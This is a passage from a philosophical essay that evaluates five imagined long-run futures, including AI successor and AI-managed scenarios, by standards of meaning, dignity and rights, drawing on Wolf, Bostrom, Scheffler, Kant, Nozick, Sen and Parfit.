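On Wolf's view, a utopia of games could be meaningful if the games had forms of excellence worth loving. She dismisses a life of crosswords and sudoku but accepts basketball, because its value doesn't depend on any one player's interest in it. Suits himself was uneasy about whether games could supply meaning, and his book ends with a vision of people learning that their whole lives have been games and deciding that such lives are hardly worth living.

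As a way for people to make a real difference to others, Bostrom imagines one person pledging to be sad unless another climbs Everest. The climber would then prevent real sadness, but this seems too much like starting a fire so that somebody can enjoy putting it out. His examples of ritual and remembrance are better. If a grandmother hoped that her descendants would remember her, only they can fulfill that hope, and nobody invented it to give them something to do.

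Bostrom also suggests that a person might be oriented towards the good without producing anything. A virtuous person can love and appreciate the good things around her, and a utopia would contain more of them. He develops this into a theory of meaning as "encompassing transcendental purpose", roughly a purpose that reaches beyond a person's own existence and covers much of her life. Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't defend this theory against its rivals, and so shows only that at least one plausible theory allows for highly meaningful lives in utopia.

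Hammerton's other objection is more damaging. Bostrom argues that if lives in utopia did have less meaning, intense pleasure and beauty might make up for it. Whether they would depends on how much a loss of meaning counts against a gain in pleasure, which Bostrom never explains. A reader could therefore accept everything he predicts about life in utopia and still not know whether to want it. Anyone who uses both meaning and wellbeing as standards has the same problem.

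Perhaps a craving for purpose is just a habit of some present-day people. On his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson complains that Bostrom asks what would satisfy people much like himself, and has little to offer those who want honour, conquest or countless descendants. Bayesian Investor thinks Bostrom passes too quickly over Eastern traditions that discourage attachment to purpose. These points weaken predictions that people in utopia would be miserable. They don't affect Wolf's claim, because she thinks something is missing from Sisyphus's life even after the injection has removed his craving.

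### Wealth and the sense of meaning

No society has been post-instrumental, but people in rich societies need each other's help less to survive than people in poor ones do. Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener compared rich and poor nations in *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life* (2014), using Gallup surveys from 132 nations. PBS's *Residents of poor countries have greater sense of meaning in life* reports that the surveys covered about 140,000 people. Those in rich nations were much more satisfied with their lives, but those in poor nations were more likely to find their lives meaningful. The Dish's *Rich In Meaning* (2014) lists Sierra Leone, Togo, Laos and Senegal among the countries near the top for meaning, and all four are among the world's fifty poorest per person. The Association for Psychological Science's *Residents of Poorer Nations Find Greater Meaning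 in Life* reports that wealthier nations also had higher suicide rates.

People in poor nations were more religious, and this accounted for some of their greater sense of meaning even after Oishi and Diener controlled for education, fertility and individualism. If they are right, the decline of religion that tends to accompany wealth may harm the sense of meaning more than wealth itself does.

The evidence is thin for such a large conclusion. The American programme Today gives the survey question as "Do you feel your life has an important purpose or meaning?", and a yes-or-no answer can't distinguish a strong sense of purpose from a faint one. The surveys also compared countries at one time instead of following them as they grew richer. Patterns among nations also need not hold among individuals. *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life*, a research synthesis, reports a correlation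 of −0.33 between nations' average sense of meaning and average life satisfaction. Either average therefore accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variation in the other. Among individuals, the relationship is positive. The synthesis suggests that people in miserable conditions turn to religion to cope, which would explain both patterns.

In the first wave of the more recent Global Flourishing Study, 202,898 people in 22 countries rated their agreement with "I understand my purpose in life" from 0 to 10 (*Analytic methodology for demographic variation analyses for wave 1*). This scale can detect differences that a yes-or-no question hides, but with only 22 countries it is hard to separate the influence of wealth from that of religion.

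All these surveys measure how meaningful people feel their lives are. A rise in comfort could weaken that feeling without making anyone's life less meaningful in Wolf's sense, for instance if people stopped believing in a purpose they never had. The results are a reason to expect that some people will feel lost in a rich automated society, especially a secular one, but they don't show whether those people's lives would actually be less meaningful.

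### If nobody came after us

Samuel Scheffler argues in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that most of what people value about their lives, even though it seems to concern the present or the near future, depends more than we realise on strangers who don't yet exist. He asks us to imagine that we will live out our normal lives, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after we die. Many of us would care because people we love would die early, so he adds a case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody dies early but everyone has become infertile, so no more people will be born.

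Scheffler thinks that many activities would then lose their point. The clearest examples are projects with distant goals, such as curing cancer. He suspects that the loss would spread to writing, scholarship, politics and perhaps even ordinary pleasures, because we think of these as parts of a human history that continues. He is most struck by the contrast with how we respond to our own deaths. Everybody alive now will be dead within about 120 years, yet we carry on without much distress. If he is right, then in one respect the survival of people we will never meet matters more to us than our own survival.

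This is first a prediction about how people would react, and they might react differently. Wolf, in a commentary in the same book, suggests that caring for one another in the time left could give them reason enough to go on. Harry Frankfurt, in his commentary, points to activities whose value doesn't seem to depend on the future, such as listening to music and spending time with friends. Even if everyone did despair, their despair might not be justified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers hold that much of the meaning in present lives would remain, though there would be more if humanity continued.

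Another objection is that humanity will presumably die out some day anyway, yet few people find their work pointless for that reason. If extinction in a billion years takes nothing away from present lives, it isn't obvious why extinction in a century should take away so much. Scheffler's defenders can answer that most projects need only a certain amount of time. A cure for cancer is worth finding if many generations will use it, even if it won't be useful forever. But the last few generations would still have nobody to follow them, and if their lives were empty as a result, it is harder to see why serving them gave meaning to ours. Mark Johnston compared this reliance on later generations to a Ponzi scheme, in which each round of investors depends on the next.

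Scheffler's cases seem to show that some of the meaning in present lives, but not nearly all of it, depends on what comes later. The encyclopedia mentions three explanations philosophers discuss for why later people matter: impact, narrative and identity. If impact matters, our projects need somebody to benefit from them. If narrative matters, our projects need a place in a story that progresses. If identity matters, the people who come later must in some sense be us. AI successors could benefit from human mathematics and continue the human story, but they might not count as us.

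### Whether meaning adds up

A future could be full of meaningful lives and still have no point as a whole. Rivka Weinberg (2026), whose argument the encyclopedia quotes, denies that even a single life can have a point as a whole. She argues that the point of an effort is a valued end outside it, and a life has no such end because it includes everything the person values. The same reasoning applies more strongly to history, because nothing exists outside history for it to serve unless there is a God or some other audience.

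Lives can also be better or worse as stories, which is a different kind of significance from having a point in that sense. Philosophers who think about whole lives observe that repeating one very good day forever, as in the film *Groundhog Day*, would make for a poorer life than moving on to new things, and that a life in which someone learns from her failures is better than one where the same successes come by luck. Metz therefore counts both the parts of a life and its overall pattern. We can judge a civilisation similarly, by whether it learns from slavery and war or loses interest and spends a billion years repeating itself.

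This makes it hard to add up meaning the way the total view adds up wellbeing. Meaning has no agreed unit, and even if it did, a sum would leave out the pattern. It would also lead to a version of the repugnant conclusion, in which 10¹⁵ people who each do one slightly worthwhile thing outrank 10 billion who live like Einstein or Gandhi. A grand history also doesn't guarantee meaningful lives. Conscripts could build a magnificent monument and hate every day of it, and Wolf would find little meaning in their work.

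The number of meaningful lives still matters. It would be strange to say that a second planet of people with deep friendships and serious work added nothing. The most defensible position is probably that a greater number of meaningful lives is better, but that the variety of those lives and the overall course of their history also count, though nobody knows how to measure how much.

### The five futures

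The Bliss machines scenario ranks last by this standard. Its minds may feel that everything is profoundly significant, but they don't love or engage with anything, and without knowledge they can't appreciate the good. On Wolf's view their lives have no meaning, and filling more galaxies with such minds wouldn't add any. Only a subjectivist could rank the scenario much higher, and only if the minds cared about bliss rather than merely experiencing it.

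Managed humanity is closest to Bostrom's post-instrumental world. Its people can still have friends, raise children, make music and play games, so their lives needn't be empty, but they can't protect or promote anything large. Its history is also a poor one from the moment they hand over the decisions. Later generations exist, which answers Scheffler's worry about having no successors, but they inherit no unfinished work that depends on them.

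Common-sense utopia and Untouched cosmos both do well, and it is uncertain which does better. The utopia's freedom and variety count in its favour, though if machines do all of its science and bargaining, it will differ less from Managed humanity than it sounds. The law in Untouched cosmos rules out the enormous project of settling space, but leaving space alone may itself be a project, since leaving something alone because one thinks it valuable is a way of honouring it. The utopia's larger population is a far less decisive advantage for meaning than it was for wellbeing.

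Successor civilisation could be the best of the five or much worse, depending on what its AI beings are like and what one wants from posterity. If they love their art and knowledge, Wolf's account gives no reason to rate their lives below ours. Metz's account would need rewording to cover them, because it refers to the conditions of *human* existence. The last humans live through something like Scheffler's infertile world, but by choice and with heirs who can understand and use what they leave. Someone who cares about impact or about the story can regard that as a good ending, but someone who needs the heirs to be human would still see it as the end of posterity.

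## Dignity: worth that cannot be traded

Someone may want humanity's heirs to be human because she is fond of her own kind, or because she believes that human beings have a worth no substitute could make up for, however happy or gifted. People usually call that worth dignity. The word has several meanings, and arguments about the future often shift from one to another.

### Rank, status and quality

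For centuries "dignity" mostly meant rank. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity*, Samuel Johnson's dictionary of 1755 defined it as "rank of elevation", and the word didn't become an established term for the unearned worth of all people until about 1830 to 1850. Rank is little help in judging a whole future because it is relative, so a society can't raise everybody's rank at once.

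The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 opens by affirming the "inherent dignity" of all members of the human family. Dignity in this sense is a status that everyone has equally and nobody earns. The seventeenth-century lawyer Samuel Pufendorf noticed that people appealed to something like it when they answered an insult with "I am not a Dog but a Man as well as yourself". The philosopher Stephen Darwall thinks Pufendorf had found the idea that matters for rights. In his view, a person with this status has the authority to make claims on others, and anyone who addresses her as a responsible being already accepts that she has it.

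Dignity as a quality is an excellence of bearing or conduct, and people have it to very different degrees. *Dignity and Enhancement* (Bostrom, 2008) takes its account of this quality from the philosopher Aurel Kolnai. Kolnai's dignified person is composed and reserved, has strong feelings but controls them, and is hard to corrupt or push around. We look up to such a person, with what Kolnai called a "bowing" gesture. He also found this kind of dignity in cats, bulls, elephants and the bare plateau of Old Castile.

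A man who screams at a waiter has little dignity in Kolnai's sense, but he keeps all his dignity as a status. Darwall distinguishes two kinds of respect that fit these two senses. We owe everybody recognition respect, which means taking them into account when we decide what to do. We give appraisal respect to people such as Gandhi for the character they have shown.

### What has a price

Kant explained dignity by contrasting it with price. In *The dignity of humanity*, Bader defends a reading on which the price of a thing depends on what people can do with it. If all I want is light to read by, a candle and an electric lamp are equivalents, even though they are very different objects. We lose nothing by exchanging something that has only a price for its equivalent. Something with dignity matters beyond its usefulness, so an equally useful substitute doesn't make up for its loss.

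People also have a price in Kant's sense, because they are useful. When a waiter leaves, a café can replace him with another who is just as good without wronging anyone. But Kant forbids treating the waiter as if his only worth were his usefulness.

Bader thinks that treating dignity as just a very great value gets Kant wrong. Kant held that only a good will, the disposition to put duty before self-interest, is good without qualification. Everyone capable of acting morally has dignity, including people whose will is bad, so dignity can't be that kind of goodness. Bader also argues that, for Kant, anything good is a state of affairs that someone could bring about, such as a person's being happy. A person isn't a state of affairs. She exists before we act and limits what we may do in pursuing our other goals.

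Bader's argument about trade-offs matters most for judging futures. Even if dignity were a value that no amount of comfort or wealth could outweigh, we could still trade one person's dignity for that of two others, just as we could trade lives if killings were simply outcomes to minimise. Bader quotes Nozick, who says that if Kant had thought this way, his principle would have been "So act as to minimize the use of humanity simply as a means". Kant's actual principle forbids each of us to use anyone simply as a means.

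Someone might reply, using Pettit's distinction, that we should honour dignity rather than promote it. Bader answers that Kant derives a duty to help people in need from the same principle. Helping means bringing about good states of affairs, so we would have to both respect and promote the value of humanity. Bader thinks we can't do both to one thing, because we respect objects and promote states of affairs. But I can surely respect a person by promoting her health without promoting *her*. Bader also derives both kinds of duty from a single status, and someone who thinks of dignity as a value to be respected could probably use the same derivation. His argument about trade-offs is stronger, and it counts against any view that treats dignity as an amount.

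On Bader's account, the status determines whom we have to consider when we ask whether everyone could act on the same principle. I may push a person out of my way only if I am acting on a principle that she could equally act on towards me. I can move a chair out of my way without meeting that condition.

### Counting dignity

If dignity as status isn't an amount, a future with twice as many people doesn't have twice the dignity, just as a country with twice as many citizens doesn't have twice as much citizenship. This status governs how we treat whoever exists and gives us no reason to create more people. It also counts against the replacement that the total view allows, because an owner who deletes a digital being with dignity to make room for a happier one treats the first as exchangeable for an equivalent.

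It is less clear how to use status to rank whole futures. Asking whether a future contains any violation at all is too crude, because any large population will include some cruel people, and a peaceful world with one murder would fail the test along with a slave empire. Counting violations avoids this problem and seems harmless when we are only comparing finished histories. But anyone who used the count to decide what to do would be following the principle that Nozick said Kant did not hold.

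It is probably better to ask whether a society's institutions and everyday dealings treat everyone as having dignity, which is possible even when some people commit crimes. A dead universe is still a problem for this standard because it contains no violations and no bad institutions, so anyone who thinks it would be a bad future needs another standard to explain why.

Dignity as a quality comes in degrees, so we can roughly score it. A future in which most people are steadfast and self-possessed has more of it than one in which most are servile. But adding up dignity across people is difficult. Bostrom asks, without answering, whether it would be better to have a few supremely dignified people among many with little dignity, or a modest amount for everybody. He also thinks that if someone made millions of near-identical copies of a person, each copy might have significantly less dignity than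 the original. In that case, total dignity wouldn't grow in proportion to the number of copies.

Scoring the dignity of a whole society is harder still. Bostrom imagines a seventeenth-century English aristocrat visiting the present. The visitor admires our medicine but is appalled that we have lost an order in which everyone from the king to the lowliest servant knew their place. Many of us think losing that order made society more dignified. Bostrom expects we would find any society a few centuries from now undignified in important respects, so a low score from us would be weak evidence against it.

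### The human person as the measure

Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, or formal teaching letter, *Magnifica Humanitas*, makes dignity the measure of technological progress. A page about the letter from the Vatican's Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, also titled *Magnifica Humanitas*, calls human dignity "the criterion to orient technical progress". The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) gives the letter's subject as "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Leo signed the encyclical on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's encyclical *Rerum Novarum*, and the Vatican published it ten days later.

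Leo measures progress by the dignity of each person (paragraph 12). Taken literally, this means a change that enriches most people by degrading a few is not progress, even if it raises the average. He also treats limits as part of a human life (paragraphs 118 to 122), which implies that removing every limit would not perfect it. He holds that humanity is never to be "replaced or surpassed" (paragraph 126).

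Being replaced is different from being surpassed. The objection to replacing people fits Kant's contrast between dignity and price, since something with dignity has no equivalent. But being surpassed doesn't threaten people's equal status, because that status doesn't depend on how well they perform. Chess programs surpassed every human player without lowering anyone's standing. If it would be bad for anything to surpass humanity, the reason seems to involve the worth of the species, not just the status of each person.

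George Kateb defends a view of this kind, on which individuals have status and the human species also has "a stature beyond comparison" with other species. Humanity could lose that stature if AI systems became better at everything we are proud of. Bostrom admits that becoming the second most advanced species sounds like a demotion, but suggests that we might gain dignity by belonging to a larger group, all life from Earth, with more illustrious members. This may be weak consolation because the achievements would not be ours, but anyone who takes pride in belonging to Einstein's species already takes pride in someone else's achievements.

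### Posthuman dignity

Bostrom argues in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) that posthumans could have dignity both as a status and as a quality. By posthumans he means beings who may have indefinitely long healthy lives, much greater intelligence than ours and control over their own emotions. He points out that cancer, malaria and dementia are natural too, and that we are right to reject them. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a limit is worth keeping just because it is natural, but it doesn't refute someone who would keep some limits for other reasons.

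The political theorist Francis Fukuyama fears that we will start down a very dangerous path if we stop believing that something unique about the human race entitles all its members to a higher standing. Bostrom takes him to fear that infants, disabled people or ordinary unenhanced humans might lose some of their standing. Bostrom replies that there isn't a fixed amount of moral recognition. Western societies gave full moral status to men without property, to women and to non-white people without taking it away from anyone else. He would extend moral recognition to everyone who needs it, "flesh or silicon".

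History suggests that a society can admit newcomers without its existing members losing their standing, but those newcomers were not vastly more capable than the people who admitted them. Bostrom observes that the tallest 90 per cent of people could already gang up on the shortest tenth, and that well-organised societies don't let this happen. That is less reassuring when some beings could do without everyone else's cooperation. Bostrom treats such beings as a special case, and thinks anyone who wants to launch a superintelligent machine should have to make a strong case that doing so is safer than the alternative.

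Leon Kass, a critic of human enhancement, worries about dignity as a quality. He predicts that people who master their own nature will lose their ambitions and deeper attachments, and that each will become "a contented cow". He cites Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, but Bostrom points out that the rulers in the novel have deliberately stunted most of the characters rather than enhanced them. Real enhancements might strengthen self-control and concentration, which Kolnai would count as gains in dignity. Greater compassion could upset a person's composure, though Bostrom thinks a firm sense of purpose could contain it. He also asks how much dignity there is in watching television for four or five hours a day, and suggests that we may have more dignity to gain than to lose.

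Bostrom applies the idea to an extreme case in "Plastic World", where people can remake themselves and their surroundings at will. They can easily meet most of the urgent moral demands that occupy us now. He suggests they could keep their dignity by choosing to restrain themselves out of respect for subtler values, and he calls this a "dignity of the strong".

In The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* (2008), Charles Rubin objects that Kolnai would have disliked Plastic World. Kolnai, a Catholic convert and committed anti-utopian, thought the core of indignity was refusing to bear the tension between how things are and how they ought to be. He thought being able to endure what we get matters more than getting what we like. Rubin infers that people who can change whatever displeases them have no dignity, and he doubts that they would restrain themselves. George Orwell thought a highly mechanised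 society would produce "little fat men" rather than the athletes H. G. Wells had imagined, and Rubin expects dignity in Plastic World to become as rare as physical fitness in such a society.

Rubin seems right about Kolnai, but he exaggerates how much the people of Plastic World control. Bostrom says that resources would run short if the population kept growing, and that people could still refuse each other their love or company. A woman whose love is not returned still has something to endure, but she could edit away her sadness in a moment. Kolnai thought that adapting without resistance was the opposite of dignity, and only her own choice would keep her from adapting that way.

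A limit that someone chooses can still bring out her dignity. Few people would think a person who fasts in a house full of food is undignified because she is free to eat. So it seems too strong to say that Plastic World has no room for dignity. Rubin's prediction that it would contain little dignity is more plausible, and Bostrom admits that it is hard to predict whether the inhabitants would pay attention to the subtler values. Rubin's criticism is also about dignity as a quality. It would still be wrong to enslave a posthuman who deletes every sorrow, even if he is not admirable.

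### Is dignity just autonomy?

In a 2003 editorial titled *Dignity is a useless concept*, the bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued that in medical ethics the word means no more than respect for persons or for their autonomy, so we could drop it without losing anything. For example, a doctor who experiments on a patient without asking him violates his autonomy, and adding that the doctor also violates his dignity doesn't seem to tell us anything new. Bostrom notes that both sides invoke dignity in debates about assisted dying, which helps Macklin's case.

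Macklin's opponents can reply that respect for autonomy doesn't explain whose choices we must respect. A chess program pursues a goal, and we switch it off without asking. Dignity as status is meant to explain why a person's choices bind us and the program's moves do not. Newborn babies and people with advanced dementia also have little or no autonomy, yet most of us think it would be wrong to treat them as things. Macklin could say that "respect for persons" covers these cases too, but the phrase then means almost what other people mean by dignity. She is probably right that we could do without the word, though we would need more than autonomy to replace it.

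Respecting a person's dignity can also conflict with respecting his choices. Kant thought that a man who sells himself into slavery violates his own dignity. Someone who cares only about respecting the man's choices will find it harder to object if he chooses freely and understands the terms.

### Who can have dignity?

On Bader's reading, Kant gives dignity to every being, of whatever species, that is capable of acting morally, by which he means doing something because it is right. Any being that could set goals and work out how to achieve them but couldn't act morally, including a brilliant AI system, would be a thing and have only what Kant calls a price. If an AI system could act morally, it would have the same dignity as we do, apparently even if it felt nothing.

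This test is very hard to apply. Kant distinguishes keeping a promise because it is right from keeping it for some other reason, but the behaviour we observe may be identical. A system trained to imitate conscientious people would look conscientious whatever its reasons. We have the same trouble judging other people, but each person at least knows their own motives from the inside.

Bostrom notes that Kant's criterion also excludes small children and some people with intellectual disabilities, a problem Kant largely ignored. Giving dignity to all humans and only to humans protects every child, but without a religious premise, such as the doctrine that God made human beings in his image, it is hard to explain why belonging to a species matters so much. Fukuyama appeals to an essential human quality that he calls "Factor X", which Bostrom finds mysterious. If the capacity to feel were enough,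 many animals would qualify, and perhaps some digital minds, though most of them couldn't owe us anything in return. The most defensible view seems to be that the capacity to act morally is enough for dignity but not necessary. Some AI systems could then have dignity without anybody else losing it.

People might want to design AI systems that have moral status and enjoy carrying out tasks for us. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) argues that this would violate the systems' autonomy, even though they and their owners would all get what they want.

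One objection is that none of us chose the desires we started with. Bostrom similarly argues that a girl whose parents select her genes has as much choice about her life as one whose genes came by chance, and may have more if her parents make her healthier and cleverer. This defends such parents better than it defends the designers of willing servants, because the parents give their daughter more ways to live, while a designer who makes a being want only to serve closes off every other life for someone else's benefit.

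The designer could add that the servant wouldn't have existed otherwise and is glad to be alive. This is a good defence on the total view, but a poor one if the servant has dignity as a status. We don't think parents may bring up a child as a slave just because they had her for that purpose. The case against the designer would be much weaker if the servant could leave and could question its wish to serve, but then its owner couldn't rely on it.

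Willing servants would also tend to lack dignity as a quality. Kolnai thought it deeply undignified for a person to put himself "at the disposal of alien wants and interests" without choosing among them. A devoted nurse spends her life meeting other people's needs, but she can refuse an order she thinks is wrong. A servant designed never to refuse would be closer to Kolnai's description, however kind and capable it was. Whether AI systems with dignity should also have enforceable rights or votes is a separate question.

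### The five futures

If dignity meant humanity's place at the top, Successor civilisation would be the worst of the five for humans, apart perhaps from Bliss machines. Managed humanity would do only a little better, because something else is in charge. The other two leave open whether machines outrank people.

Judged by status, Common-sense utopia and Untouched cosmos both do well, and the utopia gets no credit for having ten times as many people. One reason for doubt about the utopia is that its digital minds could be contented servants, since such servants would also suffer very little. The judgment of Managed humanity depends on whether people can take back control of their decisions. If they can, the AI systems are like trusted experts, but if they can't, the systems treat adults as children, however kindly. The AI systems might also be willing servants, in which case both they and the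 people could have a complaint.

By Kant's criterion, nobody in the Bliss machines scenario has dignity, because minds without autonomy can't act morally. The scenario then neither respects nor violates anyone's dignity, unless the makers destroyed people to build the machines. If the capacity to feel is enough for dignity, the scenario is much worse, because somebody decided that every mind should have only one possible state.

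Successor civilisation passes the test of status. Humans die out because they freely chose not to have children, so nobody treated them as replaceable, and the AI beings also have dignity if they can act morally. Leo XIV would presumably still reject this future because humanity has been both replaced and surpassed, but a Kantian who asks only whether anyone was wronged has no reason to reject it.

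Bliss machines ranks last on dignity as a quality. Bostrom illustrates indignity with a rat that has electrodes in its brain and presses a lever for pleasure until it collapses, and the minds in Bliss machines get their pleasure without even pressing a lever. Managed humanity is the closest of the five to Kass's contented cows, although its people can still face grief or illness with composure. People in Common-sense utopia have more room to develop their own characters, but on Kolnai's view they may have too little to endure.

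Untouched cosmos probably does better, because its people could take the stars but hold back. Bostrom admires this kind of restraint, though it is less impressive if most of them obey the law only because they have to. The successors could surpass everyone if they have strength of character as well as art and knowledge, but we aren't told that they do. We also don't know whether the last humans made a considered decision to die out and stood by it, or drifted into extinction because having children was too much trouble, and the difference would matter.

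## Rights: how people are treated on the way and on arrival

Drifting into extinction may be undignified, but it doesn't wrong anyone. We wrong a person when we fail to do something we owe her, and she has a right to what we owe her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* defines a claim, the central kind of right, in terms of duty: A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. An employee has a claim to her wages because her employer owes them to her. If he gives the money to a hospital instead, he may do more good, but he still wrongs her. Some claims need no contract, such as a child's claim against abuse, which gives everyone a duty not to abuse her.

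The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished claims from powers, which enable people to change what they or others may or must do. A captain uses a power when she orders a sailor to scrub the deck, and citizens share one when they vote. People can respect all of someone's claims while giving her almost no powers, as good parents do with a small child.

Many people think we have rights because we have dignity, but the two differ. Dignity as a status is the same for everyone and can't be traded, whereas rights are specific, and people can create, transfer or waive many of them. A boxer, for example, waives her claim not to be punched but keeps her dignity. Also, not every idea of dignity supports rights. Cicero thought sensual pleasure was beneath the dignity of the human race, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Darwall's objection that this gives us a standard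 to live up to without establishing what we can claim from one another.

### Constraints and goals

When we judge a future, we can treat rights as constraints on how anyone may bring it about, or as goals, so that each violation makes the outcome worse. The two approaches give opposite answers when one violation would prevent five. Suppose a gunman is about to murder five people, and Anna can stop him only by killing Ben, an innocent bystander. If her goal is to have as few murders as possible, she should kill Ben. Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights" and rejected it. On his view, Anna must not kill Ben. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains his position with a similar case.

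This can look paradoxical, since it is odd to care so much about murder and then allow more of it. The encyclopedia traces the paradox to the assumptions that murder is wrong because of its bad results and that the bad results of several murders add up. Nozick denies that losses add up across people. He thinks society is not a larger being that gains when one person loses, because there are "only individual people, different individual people, with their own individual lives." I can sensibly have a tooth drilled to avoid worse pain later because I am the one who benefits, but Ben gets nothing from his own death.

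The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds gaps in this argument. A utilitarian can think it rational to reduce losses wherever they fall without believing in a larger being, and can regard a choice within one life as the special case where only one person is affected. And even if Ben's loss can't be balanced against other people's gains, it follows only that the gains don't justify killing him, so Nozick still has to show that killing him would wrong him.

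His argument from inviolability is stronger. If Anna could permissibly kill Ben to save five others, then none of the six would be inviolable, because anyone could permissibly use any of them to save enough other people. An opponent can reply that the five might prefer a status that obliged others to rescue them. It isn't obvious why protection from being used should matter more than being owed rescue.

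Nozick left open whether rights hold when respecting them would lead to "catastrophic moral horror". *Two Conceptions of Rights* (Brink, 2023) calls a constraint absolute if no amount of good could justify breaking it, and moderate if some amount could. On a moderate view, a surgeon may not kill one patient to save two, but might be permitted to kill one innocent person to save a vast number. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) criticizes Nozick for sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely" in his argument for rights. This criticism seems fair, because the separateness of persons is a good reason to give rights great weight, but not obviously unlimited weight.

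However, moderate constraints are easily overridden when the future is large. Suppose saving a million lives is enough to justify killing one person. If 10¹⁵ people could live in the future, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion saves a million lives in expectation, and people could claim that almost any atrocity would do that. Someone who holds a moderate view should probably say that only near-certain rescues of identifiable people can justify breaking a constraint.

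The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen preferred to treat rights as goals alongside other values. In his "goal-rights system", rights violations make an outcome worse, some more than others. In *A Coherent Goals-Rights System in the Light of Political Liberalism*, Gotoh explains that Sen saw a person's action as part of the social state, so an outcome includes what people do to each other as well as what happens afterwards.

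The lecture slides *Nozick on Rights* (2019) give a version of Sen's main example. Ten racists are following Ali to beat him up. Donna can warn him only by breaking into his house to find a note saying where he is. If the break-in counts as −15 and the beating as −50, she should break in. Ali would presumably agree, which makes the case too easy, but breaking in still seems right if the note is in a stranger's house. Someone who believes in moderate constraints can also accept this, since trespass is a minor wrong.

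Sen's weights don't rule out killing Ben. If each murder counts as −100, killing him subtracts 100 but prevents a loss of 500. Sen's answer was that people may evaluate outcomes differently depending on their own part in them, so Anna could rate a history in which she commits murder as worse than a bystander would. This can explain her refusal, but it means Anna and the bystander may rank the same two futures in opposite orders, so his answer doesn't give them a shared ranking.

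Brink notes that people use "a right" to mean either a weighty reason that other reasons can override or the final verdict on what someone is owed. If Donna ought to break in, she violates no right in the second sense. But condemning a future for violating rights in that sense would be circular, because we would already have had to decide what everyone in it was owed. A standard for judging futures therefore needs rights in the first sense, as weighty reasons.

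### Counting over long periods

If a billion people each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of suffering a serious violation during their lives, about a million of them will suffer one. If 10¹⁵ people each have a one-in-a-million chance, about a billion will. The larger society has a thousand times as many violations, although everyone in it is a thousand times safer. Ranking the two societies by their total number of violations would therefore put the more dangerous one first.

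Rates are better but have their own faults. A society of a billion people that enslaves a million has a rate of one in a thousand. Adding 999 billion free people lowers the rate to one in a million without helping the slaves. The period a rate covers also matters. Someone with a one-in-a-thousand risk of a violation each year has about an 8 per cent chance of suffering one in an 80-year life, and is almost certain to if she lives for 10,000 years. It is more informative to ask what risk each person faces over a whole life, and whether some group bears far more of it than others.

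### Whether a bad start spoils a good future

Suppose a small group uses an automated army to seize control of the world, then ends war and poverty, and three centuries later its successors govern a common-sense utopia. The coup has victims, so it makes this history as a whole worse. It is harder to say whether the coup also makes the utopia itself worse.

In Nozick's theory of property, people are entitled to what they have only if they came by it in the right way, however good the resulting distribution looks. If the same is true of political power, the utopia's rulers aren't entitled to theirs. But many present-day states began with conquest, and we don't usually think their elected governments are illegitimate for that reason. Legitimacy seems to depend on whether the wrong continues. If the utopia's people can remove their rulers, they have regained the power the group took, but otherwise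 each new generation lacks a power it should have had.

The group might say that it has more than compensated everyone. Nozick himself suggests at one point that people may cross someone's boundaries without her consent if they fully compensate her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that compensation can make up for a loss of welfare but not for the wrong of using someone. Nozick also worries that if rights protect people only against net losses, nobody has a right against interference that benefits them. Anyone who thinks a benevolent coup wrongs the people it enriches has to say that rights protect choices as well as interests.

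After three centuries the rulers have another defence. Without the coup, none of the people now alive would have been born.

### People who do not exist yet

Parfit called the difficulty behind this defence the non-identity problem. If your parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Any large change in how people live affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few centuries, entirely different people will exist than would have otherwise. In one of Parfit's cases, a community uses up its resources, and the people born centuries later live much worse than others would have lived if the community had conserved its resources. But the people who are born have lives worth living, and they would never have existed under conservation. Since using up the resources wasn't worse for them, it is hard to see how it could have violated their rights.

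A simpler objection is that people who don't exist can't have rights. In 1974 the philosopher Joel Feinberg replied that future people's rights are conditional on their coming into existence. Someone who hides a bomb under a school and sets it to explode in 150 years violates rights that the children will have when it goes off. But nobody has a right to be born, because someone who never exists never acquires any rights. So although the total view counts it as a loss when happy lives never happen, that loss can't violate anyone's rights.

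Feinberg's reply doesn't solve Parfit's problem, because the children would have been better off without the bomb. James Woodward argued in 1986 that an act can violate someone's rights without making that person worse off overall. In his example, an airline refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race, and the plane crashes. The refusal saves his life, but it still wrongs him. Similarly, a generation that poisons the water might violate its descendants' right to clean water, even if those descendants would never have existed had it lived differently.

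Parfit suggested that such people, being glad to exist, might waive the right. Some might, but their ancestors can't assume that all of them would. It is more awkward that the ancestors could have respected these people's rights only by making sure they never existed, which can't have been for their benefit. Defenders of the conditional view can compare this to a promise one knows one will break, which one shouldn't make even if the other person would have enjoyed having it. This seems to explain well why it is wrong to create people whose basic claims one will then violate, but it can't explain why we should leave our descendants more than the minimum they have a right to.

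### The Maastricht Principles

The conditional view also appears in legal writing. The *Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (Liebenberg, Khalfan and colleagues, 2023) define future generations as those that "do not yet exist but will exist", and hold that they are legally entitled to all human rights. Under the Principles, it is discrimination to value future lives and rights less than present ones, including by discounting harms to them. Anyone whose conduct threatens those rights must show that it is safe, and the burden of proof grows with the scale and permanence of the threat. States violate their obligations if they develop or use AI systems that threaten future people's full enjoyment of human rights. Future generations must also have representatives, such as guardians, ombudspersons or holders of reserved seats in parliament, in decisions that affect them.

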